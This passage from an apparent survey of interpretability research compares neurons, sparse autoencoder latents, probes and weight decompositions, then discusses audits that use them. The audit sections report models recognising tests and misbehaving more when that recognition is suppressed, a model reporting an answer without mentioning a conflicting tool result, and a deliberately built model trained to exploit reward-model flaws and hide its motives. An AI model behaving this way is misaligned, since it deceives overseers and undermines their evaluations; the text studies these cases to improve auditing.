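This shows that later layers can respond very nonlinearly to a direction. But training searched for vectors with these effects, so those vectors may trigger responses that never occur on ordinary text, as in the subspace illusion. Hewitt anticipates this objection and sees no reason to consider SAE directions more natural.

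### Are neurons the right units after all?

The neurons considered here are in the model's MLP layers, which process each token separately. The architecture already specifies these neurons, so researchers do not have to recover them. The choice of axes matters because a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. For example, ReLU changes the vector (1, −1) to (1, 0). If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same vector becomes (1.41, 0), and ReLU leaves it unchanged. Neurons are also variables that the network itself computes. None of this shows that each neuron stands for a single concept.

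Researchers gave up on neurons mainly because they looked polysemantic. Many took this as a sign of superposition, but it is weak evidence because training can favour polysemantic neurons even without superposition. In the four-context example from Bricken and colleagues, which involves no superposition, a neuron that fires in two contexts gives a lower loss (0.69) than one that fires in a single context (0.82).

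The preference depends on the loss that language models use. If we score the same predicted probabilities by squared error, both neurons have an average error of 0.5. SAEs are trained on squared error, which doesn't create this particular incentive to mix contexts. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* also treats polysemanticity and superposition as separate ideas.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata went further and argued that researchers had misread the original evidence for superposition. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image model. Cammarata had helped find a well-known circuit in which information about cars seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could read it back out. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. Almost none of the neurons in the model's last layer were easy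 to interpret, but 99–100% were in a version with a changed architecture and the same size and training data.

For language models, Cammarata gives preliminary estimates from neurons in Qwen3-32B. A neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so the estimates cover each sign, or pole, separately. About 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% were not yet understood. By contrast, a human rater gave the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

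These percentages depend heavily on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself". He calls this recursive generalization, because the neuron comes to detect related inputs during training. This history explains why the inputs share a neuron, but someone who sees the neuron fire still doesn't know which input is present. Cammarata acknowledges that the figures also change with how many weak activations the audit includes, and warns against relying on a single score. The 90% is hard to judge without knowing how random directions would score in the same audit, since annotators of BERT found patterns for random directions as often as for neurons.

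The companion paper has more exact tests. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small subnetworks (experts). They report three main results:

- Few neurons matter at a time. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert neurons to zero on each pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.
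- Most neurons have one main function. Tigges and colleagues traced what activates each neuron and what later neurons do with its output, then grouped its activity by function. Most neurons had either one group or one that mattered far more than the others.
- Descriptions predict activity. Given a description written by an AI agent, a judge model could tell whether a neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy, compared with random text.

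As with SAE latents, the 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because random text rarely contains anything close to a neuron's subject. Much too broad a description could therefore still score well. For example, "American places" might pass as the description of a neuron for Colorado.

A better test replaced a neuron's strong activations with values that a judge predicted from the description. This recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron. If ablation raised the loss by 10 units and a perfect simulation could undo 8 of them, the predicted values would undo about 5.8. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture much of what the neurons do for the model, at least when the neurons fire strongly. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

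Other evidence comes from what neurons add to the model's output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that looks polysemantic from its inputs, because it activates for both the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it promotes the word "John" in both cases. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

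However, Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented related concepts, so the fact was readable but spread across them. A neuron can therefore have a clear meaning and still be only part of a factor. Researchers then have to find the other neurons that belong with it, though they don't have to split the neuron itself.

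### Objections to the case for neurons

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news article based on reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that three prominent researchers were unconvinced by Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that it is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' internal processes. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said that the work is interesting but doesn't significantly change the big picture. The companion paper, published after these comments, addresses part of Potts's objection by testing descriptions against the model's behaviour. It doesn't address Hilton's, because describing single neurons is a small part of explaining what a model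 does.

Whether neurons are sparse also depends on whether one measures the share or the number of neurons needed. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The share also fell and the number rose with size in every other family of dense (non-mixture-of-experts) models in the study.

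The 92.2% figure excludes one expert that is always active, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. If this expert is included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the active neurons together keeps 12% for the same rise in loss.

In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the apparent selectivity of expert neurons came from how the model routes tokens to experts. For example, a neuron that receives only legal text will appear to be selective for legal text. inneratom-ai has not checked for this effect in the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where routing depends much less on token identity.

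In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents for tracing circuits, the parts of a model responsible for a particular behaviour. This may be consistent with the high counts above, because a model could need only a few neurons for one behaviour and still need hundreds of thousands to preserve everything it predicts about a token.

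Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests a middle position, in which models compress many factors into overlapping directions (superposition) in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. The residual stream needs compression much more. In GPT-2 Small, for example, 36,864 MLP neurons all write to a stream of just 768 numbers. Linsefors thinks superposition in the neurons as well would cause too much interference, and doubts that correcting the errors would be worthwhile.

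If Linsefors is right, an SAE trained on MLP neurons, such as that of Bricken and colleagues, is designed to find more factors than there are neurons, when there may not be that many. The case for SAEs on the residual stream, such as those for Claude 3 Sonnet, would remain. Each vector there is the sum of the outputs of many neurons and attention heads, so being able to interpret individual neurons would not be enough to interpret the vector.

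The connections between units are also hard to interpret. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) still describes neurons as polysemantic, but its main argument would also apply to perfectly monosemantic units. Any two units are connected through the residual stream, where their directions overlap. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04 in magnitude, so a unit in one layer has small accidental connections to nearly every unit in the next. Some accidental connections can be large, even between units that are never active together. Reading the weights between units can therefore lead someone to infer connections that the model doesn't use, even if the units are the right ones.

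### Decomposing the weights

Another approach looks for units in the weights instead of the activations. A weight matrix W can be written as a sum of simple parts:

Wx = u₁(v₁·x) + u₂(v₂·x) + u₃(v₃·x) + …

Each part measures how far the input x extends along a direction v, then adds another direction u, scaled by that amount, to the output. The parts should add up to the original weights, with only a few needed on any one input.

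*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applies a method of this kind, adversarial parameter decomposition, to a language model. The method finds interpretable parts, including two that together detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is". Parts of attention layers typically span several heads, so individual heads are not the natural units there. The paper also edits the model's algorithm by changing the parts by hand. The method found fewer active parts in the MLP layers than there are neurons, which Linsefors cites as evidence against superposition in neurons.

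Different sets of parts can add up to the same original weights. For example, we can divide a matrix that copies two numbers unchanged into one part that copies the first number and one that copies the second. We can also divide it into parts along the diagonals (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), which add up to the same matrix. If every input has the form (z, 0) or (0, z), the first division needs one part per input and the second needs two, so a preference for using few parts per input selects the first. The same preference selects the second division if the inputs lie along the diagonals. As with an SAE, the choice of parts depends on the data and on the assumption that the right description is sparse.

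Weights do impose a useful extra constraint, however. In the animal-drawing network, the later layers read fifty attributes. Suppose we give one of those layers a separate part for each of the thousand animals. On a giraffe, only the giraffe part should be needed. If we also require that removing any of the other parts leaves the layer's output unchanged, the lion part must contribute nothing on a giraffe, or on any other animal except a lion. The direction it reads must then be perpendicular to the other 999 animal vectors. Those vectors span all fifty dimensions, so no such direction exists. The list of animals would therefore fail this test, even though an SAE could learn it and it could pass the usual interventions.

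Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, instead choose among the possible divisions by decomposing activations and weights together and tying each weight component to the activation features it reads or writes. On Qwen-3-8B, this produced interpretable components that they could edit, and they used the method to recover mechanisms behind the task of choosing between "Mary" and "John". But the choice of weight components then depends on the activation features. If a feature for "starts with S" doesn't fire on "short" because of absorption, a component tied to that feature could have the same gap.

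## What features are used for and what may be claimed

People can use latents even if they aren't a model's own units, and how well this works is another source of evidence. If an SAE has found the concepts a model uses, its latents should make those concepts easier to detect or control. In 2025, three groups compared SAEs with simpler methods on such tasks, and the simpler methods nearly always performed better.

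### Detecting a concept chosen in advance

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on a front page. For each task, they trained probes on activation vectors from Gemma 2 9B. The SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between positive and negative examples. The other methods, such as logistic regression, used the activation vectors directly.

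They then chose, for each task, whichever of several methods did best on validation data. This procedure selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test result was slightly worse than without SAEs. SAE probes brought no meaningful gain with scarce data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels either.

One apparent advantage of SAE probes shrank when the baseline improved. SAE probes that used only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Taking each latent's highest value over the whole text raised this to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% against a baseline that could also use the whole text. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same thing happened throughout the project.

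One latent fires on the phrase "living room". It detected sentences containing the phrase with a score of 0.99 on the ranking measure that Heap and colleagues also used, where guessing gives 0.5. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the sentences into French, the score fell to 0.64, because the latent does not fire on the French phrase at all. Testing it only in English would have suggested that it represents the concept of a living room rather than the English phrase.

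Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how well probes recognise requests with harmful intent, a task that matters for safety. They trained the probes on some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and tested them on others. A linear probe on the activation vectors scored 0.999 on the new data. Probes using a single SAE latent could not fit the training examples well. Probes using about 20 latents could, but they did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

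Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions. These probes scored only 0.002 lower than probes on the real vectors for familiar kinds of data, but 0.048 lower on the new data. The reconstructions had evidently lost something that helps a probe generalise. After these and similar results elsewhere, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority. They still expected SAEs to be useful in some situations, but no longer expected them to transform interpretability.

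An SAE that loses to a linear probe gives only weak evidence that it has missed the true factors. A probe with enough labelled examples can learn whatever direction suits the task, and Kantamneni and colleagues accept that even a dictionary of a model's true variables might offer only a mild advantage. The French sentences and the loss in the reconstruction are stronger evidence, because they show specific things the SAE failed to capture.

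*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) points out that linear probes can fail on new combinations of familiar factors when there are more factors than dimensions. We can see why with the three arrows spread 120 degrees apart. Suppose we train a probe to detect factor 1, using inputs where factors 1 and 2 are active, which give the vector (0.5, 0.87), and inputs where factors 2 and 3 are active, which give (−1, 0). We then test it on factors 1 and 3 together, which give (0.5, −0.87). This point is equally far from both training points, so it lies exactly on the probe's boundary and the probe cannot classify it. A method that looks for two non-negative strengths would find factors 1 and 3 exactly. The paper argues that SAEs fail on new combinations too, but that researchers should improve sparse coding rather than abandon it for probes.

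### Steering towards a concept chosen in advance

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared methods for both detecting and steering on two sizes of Gemma 2. They took 500 concepts for each layer they studied from the published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. The steering score is the harmonic mean of a language model's grades, each from 0 to 2, for concept, instruction-following and fluency. These are the averages over four layers:

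| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activation vectors | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Latent that the description came from | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

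Much of the SAEs' poor detection score was due to the descriptions. Choosing a latent by labelled examples instead of by its description raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917. Wu and colleagues partly blame the automated descriptions, because they tend to mention particular tokens and miss broader ideas. But simple word counts did about as well as the latents chosen by labelled examples, so the detection task was not demanding.

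The steering results are weaker evidence about recovery. The linear probe detected concepts almost perfectly but steered worse than the SAE latents, so for probes, as for latents, doing well at one task doesn't guarantee doing well at the other. Prompting also has an advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions.

Later work has reversed part of the steering result. Arad and colleagues got better steering scores by selecting latents for their effect on the output. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, relabelled latents using people's topic tags instead of a language model's descriptions. They took user-tagged posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums and looked for latents whose activity predicted each tag, such as "baseball". They kept the 50 best matches and chose a separate steering strength for each. For several forums, these latents steered Gemma 2 9B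 about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though not as well as prompting.

The comparison with LoRA is loose because the LoRA figure comes from the original AxBench concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the forum tags, which suggests that the tags are easier. The result covers only the best matches, so it doesn't apply to every concept someone might want. The finding more relevant to recovery is that performance hardly changed when Jørgensen and Hansen stopped filtering latents by their effect on the output. Latents chosen only for what they detect often had the matching effect as well, which would be surprising if a latent's activity had little to do with its role in the model.

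### Discovering concepts nobody specified

In all these tasks, the researcher names the concept first. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that SAEs are better suited to problems where the researcher doesn't know which concept to look for. Researchers can't use a linear probe to discover such a concept, because training the probe requires labelled examples of it.

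In one example, Movva and others studied what makes people engage with news headlines. They trained an SAE on vectors representing whole texts, selected the latents that best predicted how much engagement a headline received, and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis, such as that headlines about a certain subject attract more readers. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model or using older methods of text analysis, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

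Their other main example comes from work by Lindsey and others, who used a close relative of an SAE to study how a Claude model writes rhymes. The first line ended in "grab it" and the second in "rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were already active before the model began the second line, and interventions supported the idea that the model had planned the rhyme. The latent's precision mattered because a latent for animals in general could not have shown this planning.

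An unreliable latent does less harm in this kind of work because people can check the concept without it. Once someone suspects that headlines about protests get more clicks, they can label the headlines directly and discard the SAE. If the latent missed half of all protest headlines, the new labels would show that.

For the same reason, success at generating hypotheses is little evidence that latents match a model's variables. The confirmed hypothesis is about headlines and readers, and even a latent damaged by absorption could have suggested it. The hypothesis in the rhyme case, however, is about the model itself, so it needs evidence from the model.

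Peng, Movva and colleagues acknowledge the objection that the most important problems may be those where people already know the concept, such as making a model less sycophantic. Researchers can also find surprises without SAEs. Smith and colleagues noticed through a latent for question marks that all the questions in their data were in the harmless set, so a probe could have used question marks as a shortcut. Kantamneni and colleagues used latents to find similar flaws in datasets, but then found the same flaws by reading the text that most activated an ordinary probe.

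SAE research has continued despite the negative results. Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) included a new kind of SAE that works with averages over whole turns of a conversation. Much of the interest now comes from audits, in which researchers examine a model for dangerous tendencies, often without knowing what they will find.

### Latents in model audits

When Templeton and colleagues applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, they found latents related to deception, power-seeking and dangerous knowledge. They warned against inferring too much from the existence of these latents, since knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. A model trained on many novels should represent deception whether or not it deceives anyone.

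The 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used latents to study evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that latents related to evaluations, including one labelled "AI safety", fired more often over the later stages of training. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that these latents also fired on a series of emails designed to tempt the model into blackmail. When Anthropic's researchers then steered against the latents, the model mentioned being tested much less often and, in some cases, misbehaved more.

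Besides using latents, the researchers steered with directions they obtained from pairs of opposite prompts, such as one calling a scenario real and another calling it fictional. These directions don't depend on the SAE having divided the activations correctly. Transformer quotes Anthropic as concluding that the model's recognition of tests "grew more salient during training and influences some of its alignment-relevant behavior".

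That wording is roughly as strong as the evidence supports. It means that the model uses the information in some of its behaviour, without implying that "this is a test" is a single variable. Even this claim is justified only if the steering worked for the right reason. The results did not suggest hidden misalignment, since the steered model still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models.

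In a second case, from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used gradient-based attribution to estimate which latents contributed to this answer. Latents for "ends with 91" had become active while the model was still reading the problem. The model drew more strongly on this early answer than on the tool's result.

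This is a modest claim about a single response, and it fits earlier results from a different method. Those results also included references to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers therefore concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. Someone who saw only that a "deception" representation was active could easily have drawn the more alarming conclusion.

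Latent labels make such mistakes easy. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, lists latents labelled "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". The last latent may respond to text about guilt or contribute to an apology, but its label doesn't show that the model feels guilty or has done anything wrong.

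### A misaligned model with a known motive

Because nobody knows the right answer in an ordinary audit, researchers at Anthropic deliberately built a misaligned version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. It exploits flaws in the reward models that score chatbots' answers during training. The researchers first trained it on documents about an invented University of Oxford study of 52 such flaws. They then trained it to act on 47 of them, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide its reasons. An AI agent acting as the auditor succeeds if it works out the motive behind the odd behaviour.

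How much an SAE helped auditors depended heavily on its training data. In earlier experiments, auditing agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the misaligned model, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the auditing game with an SAE trained only on general text. It had latents for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but apparently none for the idea of reward-model bias that connected them, and it did not reliably help the auditor. They raise the possibility that SAEs had worked in the earlier experiments partly as a search engine for incriminating training documents.

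Their alternative, the natural language autoencoder, describes an activation vector in ordinary sentences. One copy of the language model turns the vector into text, and a second copy tries to rebuild the vector from that text alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors with this tool found the hidden motive 12–15% of the time without access to the model's training data. Without the tool, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

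These explanations also need independent checks. They sometimes contain made-up details, such as a phrase about a white jacket that is not in the input. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training while reconstruction improved, so here too, better reconstruction does not guarantee a truer description. Anthropic reads the explanations for recurring themes and tries to confirm a finding by other methods before fully trusting it. For example, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, researchers looked for faulty training data because of explanations of this behavior, and they found it.

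### What each claim requires

Reports about latents often move from one claim to a stronger one without new evidence. The table lists five claims about a concept X, from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence required | Commonest way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The latent fires on X | Examples from all levels of activation, plus separately labelled examples of X in varied settings | The description fits the strongest examples, but the latent misses other cases, such as "living room" in French |
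| The activations carry X | A probe or latent detects X in new kinds of text, and does better than simple cues such as word counts | The probe detects something that usually accompanies X |
| The model uses X | Ablation and steering have the predicted effect on new prompts, at natural strengths, and much more so than random directions | The edit works through another factor, or by damaging the model |
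| X is one of the model's basic variables | All of the above, plus similar latents across seeds and dictionary sizes, and correct predictions about new combinations that rival descriptions get wrong | The latent is a mixture, or one piece of a larger factor |
| No latent for X means no X | Proof that the SAE would have a latent for X if the model represented it, and failure to find X by other methods | The SAE is too small, or its training data had too few examples of X |

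The latents for evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 are active on the blackmail emails, which supports the claim that they fire on test-like scenarios. The results of steering with directions from two sources are evidence that the model uses the information. The published descriptions of the audit don't show that evaluation awareness is a basic variable. The model might instead combine separate signs of artificiality, such as an implausible plot and a conveniently placed secret. An auditor doesn't need to settle this to find out whether test awareness affects behaviour, but someone who wants to remove test awareness completely does, because other signs could remain after the latents are removed.

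The activations can also contain information about X when no latent does. In the harmful-intent experiment, the linear probe is good evidence that the activations contain information about intent, even though no single latent captured it. It is still unclear whether the model represents intent as one variable. Smith and colleagues suggest that the probe may combine many concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would have no single latent for harmful intent. They also suggest that the concept may exist but the SAE learned it badly.

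### When no latent is found

Inferring that a model isn't deceiving anyone because no latent for deception fired is much riskier than inferring deception because one did fire. A dictionary can lack latents for things the model knows. Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs in their largest dictionary, even though Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of them and name many streets in some.

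We can use that 60% for a rough calculation. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model represents some concept, and that an SAE has a latent for 60% of the concepts the model represents and for none that it doesn't. If we search for a latent for the concept and find nothing, the chance that the model represents it is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or about 29%. The SAE would have to cover about 95% of the model's concepts to bring that chance down to 5%, and we would have to be sure that we hadn't overlooked the latent because of a bad description.

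Coverage is probably worse for the concepts auditors care about most. Templeton and colleagues found that a concept had roughly an even chance of getting its own latent if it appeared about once in every N tokens of the training data, where N is the number of latents that ever fire. By this rule, a dictionary would need around a billion working latents to have an even chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. Their largest dictionary had 12 million working latents. SAEs also recover rare factors poorly on artificial data.

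The deliberately misaligned model shows how this could mislead a real audit. Its builders know that it learned about reward-model bias, and natural language explanations mentioned the idea, but the SAE trained on general text seems to have had no latent for it. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the explanation tool on a later layer, its explanations also missed the idea, although they still mentioned individual quirks. A search that finds nothing is therefore informative only if the same SAE, at the same layer, can find similar concepts that researchers have planted in the model.
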